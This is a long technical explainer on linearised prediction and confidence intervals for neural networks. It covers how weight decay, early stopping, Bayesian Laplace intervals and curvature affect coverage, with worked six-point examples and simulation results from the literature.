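In the linear approximation, the leave-one-out residual has variance σ²/(1 − h), so the average squared residual again overestimates σ². Shen and colleagues divide the sum of squared residuals by the sum of 1/(1 − h) over the training points, which makes the estimate unbiased when N exceeds q.

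The shortcut fails when a point's leverage is close to 1. In the simulation with 30 points and noise variance 0.010, the mean squared leave-one-out residual was 0.023 with two hidden units, 0.024 with three and 43 with four. When the fit is exact, the formula gives 0/0 for every point. For linear regression, a replacement formula uses the inverse of the N-by-N matrix JJᵀ. Shen and colleagues show that the noise estimate based on this formula is too high on average, by an amount that depends on the unknown true function.

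Repeated measurements at the same input give an estimate of σ² that does not depend on the network. With two observations at an input, half their squared difference has expected value σ². With more repeats, the user sums the squared deviations of the observations from the mean at their input, then divides by the number of repeated observations minus the number of distinct inputs among them. This divisor is also the degrees of freedom for the t-value.

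The elasticity data of Rivals and Personnaz include repeated measurements, which give a noise variance of 0.0338. A linear model of the same data gives s² = 0.238, seven times as much, so most of its residual variance is systematic error, and they move on to networks. Their chosen network has s = 0.139, or s² = 0.0193, well below the estimate from the repeats. If the two figures are on the same scale and that estimate is right, the network's intervals are about a quarter too narrow. With 60 degrees of freedom, s² would rarely be that low by chance, but the estimate from the repeats also has an error, which depends on the number of repeats.

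## Weight decay and early stopping

The linearised interval was derived for a network trained to the minimum of the unpenalised sum of squared errors. Few people train networks that way, because a flexible network at that minimum has usually fitted much of the noise. Most people instead penalise large weights or stop training early, and often do both. Either measure makes the fit less sensitive to noise, so the output varies less from one data set to the next. It also biases the fit away from the true mean, and the interval does not account for this bias.

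### What the penalty does to the weights

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the sum of squared errors. Near the true weights w₀, the training cost is then approximately

‖ε − J(w − w₀)‖² + λ‖w‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (M + λI)(w − w₀) ≈ Jᵀε − λw₀, where I is the identity matrix, and so

w − w₀ ≈ (M + λI)⁻¹(Jᵀε − λw₀).

The part with ε averages to zero and has covariance

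σ²(M + λI)⁻¹M(M + λI)⁻¹.

The term containing w₀ is the same for every data set, so it is a bias. It shifts the output at a new input by −λgᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹w₀ on average. The covariance can be computed from only J, λ and an estimate of σ², but the bias depends on the true weights. Substituting the fitted weights gives a rough estimate of the bias, but subtracting this estimate undoes part of the shrinkage and brings back part of the variance.

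The effect is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of M, q perpendicular directions in weight space. Each has an eigenvalue m, the sum of squared changes in the training outputs when the weights move one unit in that direction. A large m means that the data determine this combination of weights well. The penalty changes the variance of the weight error along the direction from σ²/m to σ²m/(m + λ)² and introduces a bias that is a fraction λ/(m + λ) of the true weight in that direction.

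Where m is much larger than λ, the penalty changes almost nothing. As m falls towards zero, the unpenalised variance grows without limit, but the penalised variance peaks at σ²/(4λ), when m equals λ, and then falls to zero as well. Training leaves such a direction near zero whatever the noise does, so the weight hardly varies between data sets, and the bias is nearly the whole of the true weight. An interval built from the variance alone is therefore narrow exactly where the data say least. (The penalty also makes M + λI invertible when M is not, which is why people use it with redundant weights.)

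### Counting parameters under a penalty

De Veaux, Schumi and colleagues (1998), in *Prediction Intervals for Neural Networks via Nonlinear Regression*, built a prediction interval on this covariance. Fishkov and Panov (2022), in *Scalable computation of prediction intervals for neural networks via matrix sketching*, state it in full. In the notation used here it is

f(x, w) ± t(N − p*) · s · √(1 + gᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹M(M + λI)⁻¹g),

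with s² equal to the sum of squared residuals divided by N − p*. The effective number of parameters is

p* = trace(2H − H²), where H = J(M + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ,

and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The expression 2H − H² comes from the residuals, which in the linear approximation are (I − H)ε plus a bias term, λJ(M + λI)⁻¹w₀. The noise part has expected sum of squares σ² tr[(I − H)²], which expands to σ²(N − p*). Each eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue m, contributes 1 − λ²/(m + λ)² to p*. This is close to 1 for a well-determined direction and close to 0 for one that the penalty shrinks strongly. When λ = 0, H is the projection P onto the tangent plane, so H² = H and p* = q.

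The t-value has less justification here than in the unpenalised case. I − H is no longer a projection, so the sum of squared residuals does not follow a chi-square distribution even when the network is exactly linear in its weights. The fit and the residuals are also no longer independent, because they share some of the noise. The squared bias in the residuals makes s² too large on average, which widens the interval a little and restores some of the coverage lost to bias.

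Zapranis and Livanis summarise the findings of De Veaux and colleagues in *Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Models*. The unpenalised interval worked well with a large training set. When the training set was small and the network was trained to convergence, M could be nearly singular and the intervals were unreliable. Stopping before convergence could make the intervals too wide.

### The Bayesian interval

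A Bayesian analysis of the same network gives a different covariance. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the user describes each weight by a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/λ. This is the prior, and its inverse variance is the prior precision. Combining it with normal noise gives a posterior distribution for the weights, and the weights that minimise the penalised cost are at its peak. With the output linear in the weights, the posterior is normal with covariance

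σ²(M + λI)⁻¹.

The prediction interval then has gᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹g under the root. The posterior of a real network is not normal, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred at its peak, with a covariance determined by the curvature there. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) traces the use of this approximation with neural networks to David MacKay's 1992 work. The exact matrix of second derivatives may have negative eigenvalues, which would imply negative variances, so people usually use the Gauss-Newton matrix instead. For squared error, this is M plus the penalty term λI.

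The linearised Laplace approximation also makes predictions with the linear approximation to the network instead of the network itself. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* credits the method to Foong and colleagues in 2019, as a remedy for the severe underfitting of the ordinary Laplace approximation. Dybowski and Roberts, following MacKay, had already given an interval of this form in 2001, before the method had its current name, with a normal value in place of the t-value.

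The Bayesian variance is never smaller than the frequentist one. The difference between them is the squared bias, averaged over the prior. To prove this, write A for (M + λI)⁻¹, so that the bias in the output is −λgᵀAw₀. If w₀ is a draw from the prior, its covariance is (σ²/λ)I, and the average squared bias is

λ² gᵀA(σ²/λ)Ag = σ²λ gᵀA²g.

Adding the frequentist variance σ²gᵀAMAg gives

σ²gᵀA(M + λI)Ag = σ²gᵀAg,

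which is the Bayesian variance.

The Bayesian interval allows for bias, but only as much as the prior implies. In the linear model with known σ, its coverage is exact when averaged over both data sets and true weights drawn from the prior. For one fixed set of true weights, coverage can be higher or lower than the nominal level.

The same averaging explains why Bayesian methods count parameters differently. Maximising the probability of the data with respect to σ² gives an estimate of σ² equal to the sum of squared residuals divided by N − trace(H), not N − p*. Averaging the bias term in the residuals over the prior and adding it to σ²(N − p*) gives σ²(N − trace(H)). The Bayesian noise estimate is therefore lower, because part of the residual sum of squares is counted as bias. Dybowski and Roberts cite an experiment by Bishop and Qazaz on 100 artificial data sets of ten points each, in which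 a Bayesian noise estimate was less biased than the maximum-likelihood one.

Both counts depend on the linear approximation. One can also measure complexity directly, from how the fitted outputs respond to changes in the data or from cross-validation. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) compares two such measures for networks trained with weight decay and finds that they may diverge when the model is misspecified.

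### Six points with a penalty

The earlier example, the network a·tanh(bx) with fitted weights a = 2 and b = 1, shows the effect of these choices. We set λ = 0.5 and keep the fitted weights and the residual sum of squares of 0.16 unchanged to isolate the effect on the formula. The eigenvalues of M are 5.70 and 0.56, so the penalty has little effect in the first direction and is about as large as the eigenvalue in the second. The effective number of parameters p* is 0.99 + 0.78 = 1.77, while trace(H) is 1.45.

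The last column below gives the bias in the output if the true weights are also 2 and 1.

| x | Leverage, no penalty | Bayesian term | Frequentist term | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.198 | 0.152 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.220 | 0.196 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.306 | 0.213 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.457 | 0.279 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.505 | 0.302 | −0.31 |

The penalty cuts the frequentist term by about a fifth at x = 1, among the data, and by two thirds at x = 10, far outside the data, where the bias is twice as large. It narrows the interval most where the data constrain the output least, which is also where the bias can be largest.

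With p* = 1.77, s is 0.194 and the t-value is 2.72. The half-width of the 95% prediction interval falls from 0.621 to 0.578 at x = 1, and from 0.763 to 0.603 at x = 10. However, the fit is biased, which reduces coverage. If σ is known to be 0.2, so that there is no error from estimating it, the bias at x = 10 is 2.8 times the frequentist standard error, and a 95% confidence interval would contain the true mean in about 19% of data sets. Bias affects the prediction interval less, but its coverage would still be only about 72%.

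The Bayesian intervals do somewhat better, with 39% and 77%, but still fail because the prior is too narrow. With σ² = 0.04 and λ = 0.5, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.28, so the true weights of 2 and 1 are 7 and 3.5 standard deviations from zero. The prior implies a typical bias of 0.09 at x = 10, but the actual bias is 0.31.

### Choosing λ

A λ of 0.5 is thus far too strong for this problem, and a method that learns λ from the data should notice. MacKay's approach, often called empirical Bayes, picks the λ that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data after averaging over the prior. For a model linear in its weights, setting the derivative to zero gives

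λ = σ² trace(H) / ‖w‖².

Because H depends on λ, the user applies the formula repeatedly, recomputing H each time. The formula sets the prior variance to the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of weights the data determine. With the six-point weights, it gives λ = 0.016, about a thirtieth of the value above.

At that value the penalty does little harm. The Bayesian and frequentist terms at x = 10 are 0.864 and 0.843, and the bias is 0.015, less than a tenth of the standard error. The mean squared error of the fitted output (its variance plus its squared bias) is 4% lower than without a penalty. With λ = 0.5, it is three times the unpenalised value.

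*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the same approach for modern networks, where λ sets the scale of the uncertainty. The marginal likelihood of a deep network is intractable, so the chosen λ maximises an approximation to it. This approximation uses the same linearisation as the interval, so an error in the linearisation may affect both.

In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. This rescaling also leaves gᵀM⁻¹g unchanged, but it changes gᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹g, so a penalised interval can depend on how the weights happen to be scaled. Training with the penalty fixes the scaling at the minimum, but if the user adds λ afterwards, the scaling may mostly reflect the starting weights.

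Adding λ after training is a common shortcut. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) does this for the last layer of a network. It selects the prior precision after training, keeps the fitted weights, and treats them as approximately the peak of the new posterior. This avoids retraining, but the identity proved above no longer holds. If the weights came from an unpenalised fit, they have no shrinkage bias and their variance is still σ²M⁻¹, so the Bayesian formula with λ > 0 understates how much the output varies between data sets. In the six-point example, the confidence interval at x = 10 would be 25% too narrow with λ = 0.5 and about 1% too narrow with λ = 0.016.

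### The case against penalised intervals

Rivals and Personnaz object to both weight decay and early stopping. They argue that only the minimum of the plain squared error gives an unbiased estimate, so either practice leads to "questionable" confidence intervals. They train without a penalty and discard any network whose Jacobian is so close to singular that some of its weights must be useless.

The six-point example with λ = 0.5 supports them, and the frequentist formula gives the user no sign of the problem. *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from simulations, in which the standard errors stayed accurate but the coverage of confidence intervals fell mildly when the true function changed. It attributes the fall to bias and describes removing such bias as an open problem.

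Leaving out the penalty does not eliminate bias, because a network that is too small is also biased. When Rivals and Personnaz fitted 30 points from a rippled curve, their procedure rejected the largest network and selected one with two hidden units. They acknowledge that this network is too small to approximate the curve well and that its confidence interval is less accurate than the one from 200 points. The fitted output was flat over half of the input range, and its estimated variance there was low, although the true curve still had ripples. A larger network with a mild penalty might have done better or worse, but in either case the user has to choose between two sources of bias, and the width of the interval accounts for neither.

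The size of the bias also matters more than its existence, and with λ = 0.016 it was negligible. *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* varied weight decay between 0.002 and 0.0002 and training length between 300 and 700 epochs (passes through the data), and the estimated standard errors matched the observed ones throughout. This supports the variance estimates but gives little evidence about bias under a heavier penalty.

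The objection is strongest for confidence intervals. A bias that is small compared with σ has little effect on the coverage of a prediction interval. For example, a bias of a fifth of σ lowers 95% coverage by only about half a percentage point if weight uncertainty is negligible. It would be reasonable to use a penalised prediction interval with a λ that the data support, but to distrust a penalised confidence interval wherever the penalty has sharply reduced the leverage. If M is invertible, computing the leverage with and without λ shows where this happens.

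### Early stopping

Stopping early has a similar effect to weight decay, but it gives no λ to put in the formula. In the region where the output is linear in the weights, plain gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, with a small step size η, moves the weights towards the least-squares solution. Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue m, k steps move them a fraction 1 − (1 − ηm)ᵏ of the way from their starting point to that solution. Weight decay moves them a fraction m/(m + λ) of the way from zero to the same solution.

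When m is small, these fractions are about ηkm and m/λ, so stopping after k steps resembles a penalty of λ = 1/(ηk). The match fails for larger m because the remaining distance shrinks exponentially with m under gradient descent but much more slowly under weight decay. In the six-point example, ηk = 2 should correspond to λ = 0.5. Gradient descent with very small steps covers 67% of the distance in the poorly determined direction and 99.999% in the other, while weight decay covers 53% and 92%. Matching the effect of early stopping would require λ = 0.27 in the first direction and 0.00006 in the second.

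Early stopping pulls the weights towards their random starting values rather than towards zero, as weight decay does. The stopping time usually depends on the validation error, which is noisy and would differ in another sample.

De Veaux and colleagues found that using the unpenalised formula on a stopped network tends to give intervals that are too wide. The term gᵀM⁻¹g applies to weights that have fully fitted the noise, which early stopping prevents. The divisor N − q is also too small, because the stopped network has fitted less noise than q parameters could. With 50 points, 40 weights and an effective number of parameters of 20, the sum of squared residuals averages at least 30σ². Dividing it by 10 gives an s² that averages at least 3σ², which makes the interval at least 73% too wide, before accounting for any change in the t-value.

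For plain gradient descent, the fractions above could replace m/(m + λ) in the variance and in p*. This rarely helps in practice. The gradients change during training, and popular optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the weights do not approach the solution along the eigenvectors of M. Fishkov and Panov, for example, train with Adam and tune the number of epochs on validation data. Their interval accounts for the penalty λ, but not for any shrinkage from limiting the number of epochs.

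Retraining on resampled data removes the need to find λ, because each new network can go through the same stopping procedure. Heskes trains and stops every network in his ensemble on its own resample, so the spread of their outputs includes the effect of stopping, but it does not include any bias that all the networks share.

### Which λ belongs in the formula

Even with ordinary weight decay, the decay constant set in the training software (c in the table) often differs from the λ in the formulas above. Those formulas assume that the cost is the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights. For other costs, λ is the coefficient on the sum of squared weights after the whole cost is multiplied by the factor that turns its error term into the sum of squared errors.

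| Training cost | λ in the interval |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors + c × sum of squared weights | c |
| Half the sum of squared errors + (c/2) × sum of squared weights | c |
| Half the sum of squared errors + c × sum of squared weights | 2c |
| Mean squared error + c × sum of squared weights | Nc |
| Mean squared error, with c × weight added to the gradient | Nc/2 |
| Negative log-likelihood + (c/2) × sum of squared weights | cσ² |

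The conversion from a mean to a sum is the easiest to miss and causes the largest error. With 10,000 training points, a decay constant of 0.0001 on the mean squared error corresponds to λ = 1. Using 0.0001 in the formula would give nearly the unpenalised leverage, even though training had shrunk the weights considerably. Rescaling the outputs also changes λ, because it changes the squared errors but not the penalty on a given set of weights.

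Software defaults can also create a mismatch between the penalty used in training and the one used to compute the interval. RDocumentation's *nnetPredInt* page, which cites De Veaux and colleagues, describes an R function that computes intervals for trained networks. Its λ, for use when the Jacobian is singular, defaults to 0.5. One example on the page trains a network on 300 points with a decay of 0.0005 but leaves λ at its default when computing the intervals. If the Jacobian were singular, the interval would be computed with a penalty a thousand times stronger than the one used in training, and would be too narrow.

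Dybowski and Roberts give a confidence interval for networks trained with the penalty (α/2) times the sum of squared weights, and credit it to Tibshirani's *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models* (1996). Its variance is gᵀ(H/σ² − α)⁻¹g. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, not the matrix used for p*. If that error is the squared error alone, the minus sign must be a plus, because the penalty adds curvature to the cost. With a minus sign, a stronger penalty would widen the intervals. In the six-point example, subtracting 0.5 from the diagonal of M raises the leverage at x = 10 from 0.887 to 7.96, and subtracting 0.6 makes it negative, which is impossible for a variance.

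The minus sign would make sense if H/σ² already included the penalty. Subtracting α would then remove the penalty and leave the unpenalised variance, evaluated at the penalised weights. It could also be a sign error made in converting from the log-likelihood, whose second derivatives are negative at a maximum, to the error. Dybowski and Roberts add the penalty in their Bayesian interval a few pages later. If the minus sign is changed to a plus, H is computed from the squared error alone, and M then replaces H, this formula has the same weight-uncertainty term as the Bayesian one, σ²gᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹g with λ = ασ². The corrected formula is therefore the Bayesian one, and its intervals differ in width from those of De Veaux and colleagues even when every constant is right.

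## Curvature and the limits of local linearity

A linearised interval can be wrong even when training used no penalty, because a network is not a linear function of its weights. The error depends on how far the output departs from its linear approximation over the range of weights that are plausible given the data. It does not depend on whether the output is linear in the input. For example, a cubic polynomial in x is linear in its coefficients, so the linear regression formula is exact for it. The model eᵇx is linear in x but nonlinear in the weight b, so the formula is only approximate.

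Suppose the noise displaces the fitted weights by δ. The output at x then changes by

gᵀδ + ½δᵀKδ + higher-order terms,

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights. The linearised interval keeps only the first term. If new data come from the same range of inputs, typical displacements are proportional to σ/√N, so the second term is proportional to σ²/N. Relative to the first term it therefore shrinks as σ/√N. Four times as much data halves it, and doubling the noise doubles it. Steep functions make it larger because few training inputs fall on the steep part, which leaves the weights that control it poorly determined.

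Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025) show in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* that if the weights are normally distributed with a covariance proportional to 1/N, and the second derivatives are bounded, the error in the linearised variance shrinks at least as fast as N^−1.5. The variance shrinks only as 1/N, so the relative error tends to zero as N grows, but the result does not establish how large N must be for that error to be small.

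Huang and He (2024), in *Nonlinear Regression Analysis*, show how sample size affects the confidence regions for a saturating curve with two parameters. With 50 points, the elliptical region from the linear approximation differs greatly from the likelihood-based region, which follows the curvature more closely. With 100 points, the two regions are more alike.

### Two kinds of curvature

Bates and Watts (1980) distinguished two reasons why a linear approximation can fail, both visible on the curved surface of possible training outputs. If the weights move at constant speed in a direction d, the training outputs move along this surface with velocity Jd. Their acceleration at training input i is dᵀKᵢd, where Kᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives at that input.

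The part of the acceleration perpendicular to the tangent plane gives the intrinsic curvature, which measures how quickly the surface bends away from the plane. The part within the plane gives the parameter-effects curvature, which arises when equal steps in the weights produce steps along the surface that vary in length or direction. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010) describes it as the curvature of the coordinate mesh. Each curvature is the length of the corresponding part divided by the squared length of Jd, and multiplying by s√q makes it dimensionless.

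In the six-point example, where the network is a·tanh(bx) with a = 2, b = 1 and s = 0.2, the largest curvatures in any direction are 0.17 (intrinsic) and 1.08 (parameter-effects). SAS's *Measures of Nonlinearity and Diagnostics* compares these with 1/√F, where F is an upper quantile of the F-distribution with q and N − q degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, this limit is 0.38 here. The surface is therefore fairly flat over the plausible region, but the lines of constant a and constant b form a very uneven grid on it.

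Bates and Watts examined 24 published data sets and found that intrinsic curvature was smaller than parameter-effects curvature in every one. R Documentation's *Relative Curvature Measures for Non-Linear Regression* describes a function that computes root-mean-square versions of both, with a suggested warning threshold of 0.3.

Such thresholds are only rough guides. In *A Note on Parameter-Effects Curvature*, Cook and Witmer (1984) compared linearised confidence regions for parameters with exact ones in two models. The agreement was good in a growth model with high parameter-effects curvature, but could be quite poor in the other model even when that curvature was low.

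### Relabelling the weights

The uneven grid matters less for intervals around the output than for intervals around individual weights. Suppose the user describes the same network by new weights v, related to w by a smooth one-to-one function with an invertible matrix of derivatives A = ∂w/∂v. By the chain rule J becomes JA and g becomes Aᵀg, so M becomes AᵀMA. The leverage is then

(Aᵀg)ᵀ(AᵀMA)⁻¹(Aᵀg) = gᵀA A⁻¹M⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹Aᵀg = gᵀM⁻¹g.

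The prediction and s² do not change either, so the interval is the same for every labelling. The interval is therefore exact whenever some labelling makes the model linear, even if the user never finds it. Chen and Jennrich (2011), in *Linearization Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression*, give the example of a line through the origin with slope θ³. The output is far from linear in θ, but its linearised interval is exact because it equals the interval from ordinary linear regression with the slope as the parameter.

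Low intrinsic curvature is not quite enough for a good interval at a new input. The output there must also be close to a linear function of position on the surface. This condition may fail outside the range of the data.

Chen and Jennrich also simulated linearised intervals for 40 parameters in 14 standard nonlinear models, with 1,000 fits per model. Coverage of nominal 95% intervals was between 93.5% and 96.6% for 35 of the parameters, and between 83% and 90% for the other five. One of the five, a parameter with a true value of 49,577, had coverage of 83%. Replacing this parameter with its logarithm raised coverage to 96% and did not change the intervals for the model's other three parameters.

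Weight decay breaks the invariance. After relabelling, the penalised matrix is AᵀMA + λI, but keeping the leverage the same would require Aᵀ(M + λI)A. The two are equal only if AᵀA = I, as when A is a rotation. The penalised interval therefore depends on the labelling, as in the earlier example where rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit changed the interval.

### Second-order terms

The quadratic term gives a rough estimate of the damage from curvature. Write C for M⁻¹ and suppose that the weight errors are normal with mean zero and covariance σ²C. Then δᵀKδ has mean σ²·trace(KC) and variance 2σ⁴·trace((KC)²), and it is uncorrelated with gᵀδ because the normal distribution is symmetric. To second order, the output therefore has

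bias ½σ²·trace(KC) and extra variance ½σ⁴·trace((KC)²).

In the six-point example at x = 1,

K = [0, 0.420; 0.420, −1.279],

which gives trace(KC) = −2.07 and trace((KC)²) = 4.39. With σ² = 0.04 the bias is −0.041, and the variance from weight uncertainty rises from 0.0101 to 0.0136. A confidence interval would need to be 16% wider to allow for the extra variance. A prediction interval would need to be only about 3% wider, because its variance already includes 0.04 for the noise of the new observation.

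Curvature reduces the coverage of confidence intervals sooner than that of prediction intervals. If the weight errors were exactly normal and σ were known, a linearised 95% confidence interval at x = 1 would contain the true mean about 90% of the time, and the corresponding prediction interval would contain a new observation about 93% of the time. With four observations at each of the six inputs instead of one, the bias would fall from 0.41 to 0.21 standard errors, and the extra variance from 35% to 9% of the linearised variance.

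These corrections depend on how the network is parameterised, although the interval does not. If the two weights were the network's outputs at x = 1 and x = 2, the output at x = 1 would be one of the weights, so K would be zero there and both corrections would vanish. Assuming normal errors in a and b is different from assuming normal errors in those outputs, and neither assumption holds exactly for least-squares estimates.

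The fitted weights also have a bias of their own, for which Box derived an approximation in 1971. In the notation used here it is

−½σ²·C·Σ gᵢ·trace(KᵢC),

summed over the training inputs. In the example it is +0.026 for a and +0.018 for b. Multiplied by g, this raises the output at x = 1 by 0.035 and cancels most of the −0.041, leaving a bias of −0.006. For the line with slope θ³ the cancellation is complete. At x = 10, by contrast, K is almost zero and trace(KC) suggests no bias, but the bias in a raises the output by 0.026. Anyone who wants to correct the output for bias therefore needs both terms.

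Rmazing's *Monte Carlo-based prediction intervals for nonlinear regression* applies the variance correction to a three-parameter growth curve. The first-order prediction interval is 0.7031 to 0.7930, and the second-order interval is 0.7032 to 0.7931. Drawing a million sets of coefficients and computing the output for each gives almost the same limits. The article concludes that intervals for most nonlinear models are quite asymmetric, but the asymmetry in its example is negligible.

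The correction can also be too small. It ignores third derivatives, which contribute at the same order. With normal errors in a and b, for example, the full variance at x = 1 is about 0.015. In a ReLU network, K also does not account for the kinks, where the second derivative does not exist. In simulations, Peddada and Haseman found cases where the standard error from linearisation severely underestimated the true one.

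### Simulations with a known answer

Rivals and Personnaz tested the linearised variance on networks whose true weights they had chosen. They kept the inputs fixed, drew 10,000 new sets of noise, retrained on each, and took the variance of the outputs as a reference. They first computed σ²gᵀM⁻¹g with the true weights and the true σ², so that any difference from the reference came from curvature, apart from simulation error. They also computed it with the fitted weights and s², as in practice, where the difference also includes errors in the derivatives and in the noise estimate.

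The first case was the network with seven weights and 50 training points, whose s² was close to the true noise variance of 0.01. The linearised variance computed with the true weights was within 0.0002 of the reference, which was a few thousandths. The linearised variance computed with the fitted weights was also accurate, and much closer to the reference than a bootstrap estimate for the same network.

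The second network had two inputs, nine weights, 100 points and ten times the noise variance. Here s² was 0.0973, slightly below the true value of 0.1, so the estimated variance was a little low almost everywhere. Otherwise, the estimate was unsatisfactory only near one corner of the input region, where the training inputs were sparse and the function was steep. Good average agreement is only partly reassuring, because confidence intervals are most useful in such places.

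The same paper uses a single tanh unit with 30 points to compare a gentle slope with a steep one. It also compares three estimates of the weight covariance: s²M⁻¹, s²H⁻¹, and the sandwich covariance, which places M between two copies of H⁻¹. Here H is the Hessian of half the sum of squared errors.

| | Gentle slope | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | 1 | 5 |
| Fitted slope | 0.996 | 6.58 |
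| True noise variance | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Estimate s² | 0.0132 | 0.0125 |
| Linearised variance with true weights | Almost perfect | Slightly less accurate |
| Estimates from fitted weights | Too high, because of s² | Too high, because of s² and the fitted slope |

If the inputs are evenly spread from −3 to 3, the linearised standard error of the slope is 0.07 in the gentle case and 0.76 in the steep one, or 7% and 15% of the slope. The fitted slope of 6.58 in the steep case is about two standard errors too high. The variance of the output at the middle of the step is proportional to the slope, so this error makes the variance estimate there 32% too high. Combined with the 25% error in s², it makes the estimate about 65% too high. Most of this error comes from using the fitted weights in place of the true ones, and second-order terms computed at the fitted weights would not remove it.

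The three covariances gave similar results in both cases. The one based on M best matched the shape of the reference in the gentle case and takes the least computation, so Rivals and Personnaz see no reason to prefer the others when the model is correct.

### Checking a fitted network

A user who does not know the true weights can still imitate the reference calculation by treating the fitted network as the truth, adding simulated noise of variance s² to its outputs at the training inputs, retraining from the fitted weights, and repeating the process. The variance of the retrained networks' outputs at each input should be close to s²gᵀM⁻¹g. With 200 repetitions, the simulated variance has a standard error of about 10%, which is small enough to detect serious curvature. The check assumes that the network is about as curved near its fitted weights as it is near the true ones. In the steep example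 above, the simulated data would come from a slope of 6.58 rather than 5.

Chen and Jennrich's diagnostic needs only a few refits for each new input. The user adds a multiple of JM⁻¹g to the fitted training outputs, since this is the direction in which noise most changes the output at x. The user then refits the network to these artificial data and divides the change in the output at x by √h, recomputed at the new weights. If linearisation is adequate, this ratio equals the length of the added vector. Chen and Jennrich convert departures from equality into an estimate of coverage, which agreed with simulation to within about two standard errors in 39 of their 40 cases.

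A faster check is to change the weights by δ without retraining and compare the actual change in the output with gᵀδ. The weight changes should follow the covariance s²M⁻¹, because changing one weight alone may take the network well outside the plausible region. The table gives two such changes for the six-point example at x = 1. In the first, b changes by one standard error and a changes by 0.15 in the opposite direction, as their correlation implies. The second is in the direction M⁻¹g, scaled to change the output by one standard error.

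| Change in weights | Linear prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| b up, a down | +0.058 | +0.020 |
| b down, a up | −0.058 | −0.103 |
| Along M⁻¹g | +0.100 | +0.091 |
| Against M⁻¹g | −0.100 | −0.110 |

The direction that matters most to first order looks acceptable, but the other shows strong curvature, so trying several directions or drawing weights at random is worthwhile. *laplax* (2025), a software package for Laplace approximations, offers both linearisation and random draws passed through the network. If the two methods agree, curvature is probably unimportant. If they disagree, the draws may still be wrong. The true distribution of the fitted weights may follow the curved grid rather than the straight axes of a normal distribution, a problem that refitting avoids.

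Another diagnostic compares two kinds of leverage, which the user may already have. SAS calls the leverage used here tangential and distinguishes it from the Jacobian leverage, which is the actual rate at which a fitted value responds to its own observation. The two are equal in linear regression. In a network, the Jacobian leverage uses the Hessian of half the sum of squared errors in place of M, and a large gap between the two leverages indicates high intrinsic curvature.

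Rivals and Personnaz suggest dividing the mean squared leave-one-out residual by the mean squared training residual, and treating a ratio near 1 as a sign that N is large enough for curvature to be small. For their selected networks the ratio was 1.1 with 200 points, 2.1 with 30 points and 1.3 for the elasticity data. However, a linear model with equal leverages would give a ratio of 1/(1 − q/N)², which is 1.1, 1.7 and 1.3 in these cases. The ratio therefore mostly reflects the number of data points per weight and is a poor direct measure of curvature.

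### Very wide networks

Adding hidden units might be expected to make a network more curved, but some networks become linear in their weights as they get wider. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain why with a network that has one input and one hidden layer,

f(x, w) = (1/√width) · Σ vᵢ tanh(wᵢx),

where each vᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1 and training changes only the wᵢ. Each weight affects only its own unit, so K is diagonal, with entries vᵢ·tanh″(wᵢx)·x²/√width. Its largest possible effect in any direction shrinks as 1/√width. The length of the gradient does not shrink, because it adds up small contributions from all the units.

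At a distance R from the starting weights, the network departs from its linear approximation by at most R²/2 times the largest absolute entry of K. With 10,000 units, x = 1 and R = 1, that is less than 0.004. Training changes each weight by only about 1/√width, but the total distance the weights move does not shrink with width. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the linearity to the small second derivatives rather than to small movements of the weights.

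The argument extends to deep networks if every hidden layer is wide and the output layer is linear. One narrow hidden layer generally destroys the effect, even if that layer is linear, and K does not vanish with width if the final output passes through a nonlinear function. The guarantee covers only a fixed distance, whereas a Bayesian prior that lets every weight vary by about 1 allows distances of about √width. At that distance, the bound in the example is 38 instead of 0.004.

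Tests of this linearity usually track changes in the neural tangent kernel, the matrix JJᵀ of inner products between gradients at different inputs. The kernel stays constant as the weights change only if the network is linear in them. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, trained networks of 2 to 32 layers to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 small images. Some networks were fully connected and others were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across an image. In both types, the kernel generally changed direction more during training as depth grew relative to width. It stayed nearly constant only in wide, shallow, fully connected networks with certain choices of starting weights.

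In convolutional networks that were shallow for their width, the kernel kept roughly the same direction but changed greatly in size. Multiplying all gradients by a common factor leaves gᵀM⁻¹g unchanged, so this change affects an unpenalised interval less than a change in direction would. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, add that even in very wide ReLU networks, where individual hidden units barely change during training, the last hidden layer as a whole changes noticeably.

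Another test is to train the linearised network alongside the full one and compare their predictions. *Position* (2026) cites such experiments on image networks and describes the agreement as close early in training, closer in wider networks, and weaker once the network's learned features begin to change.

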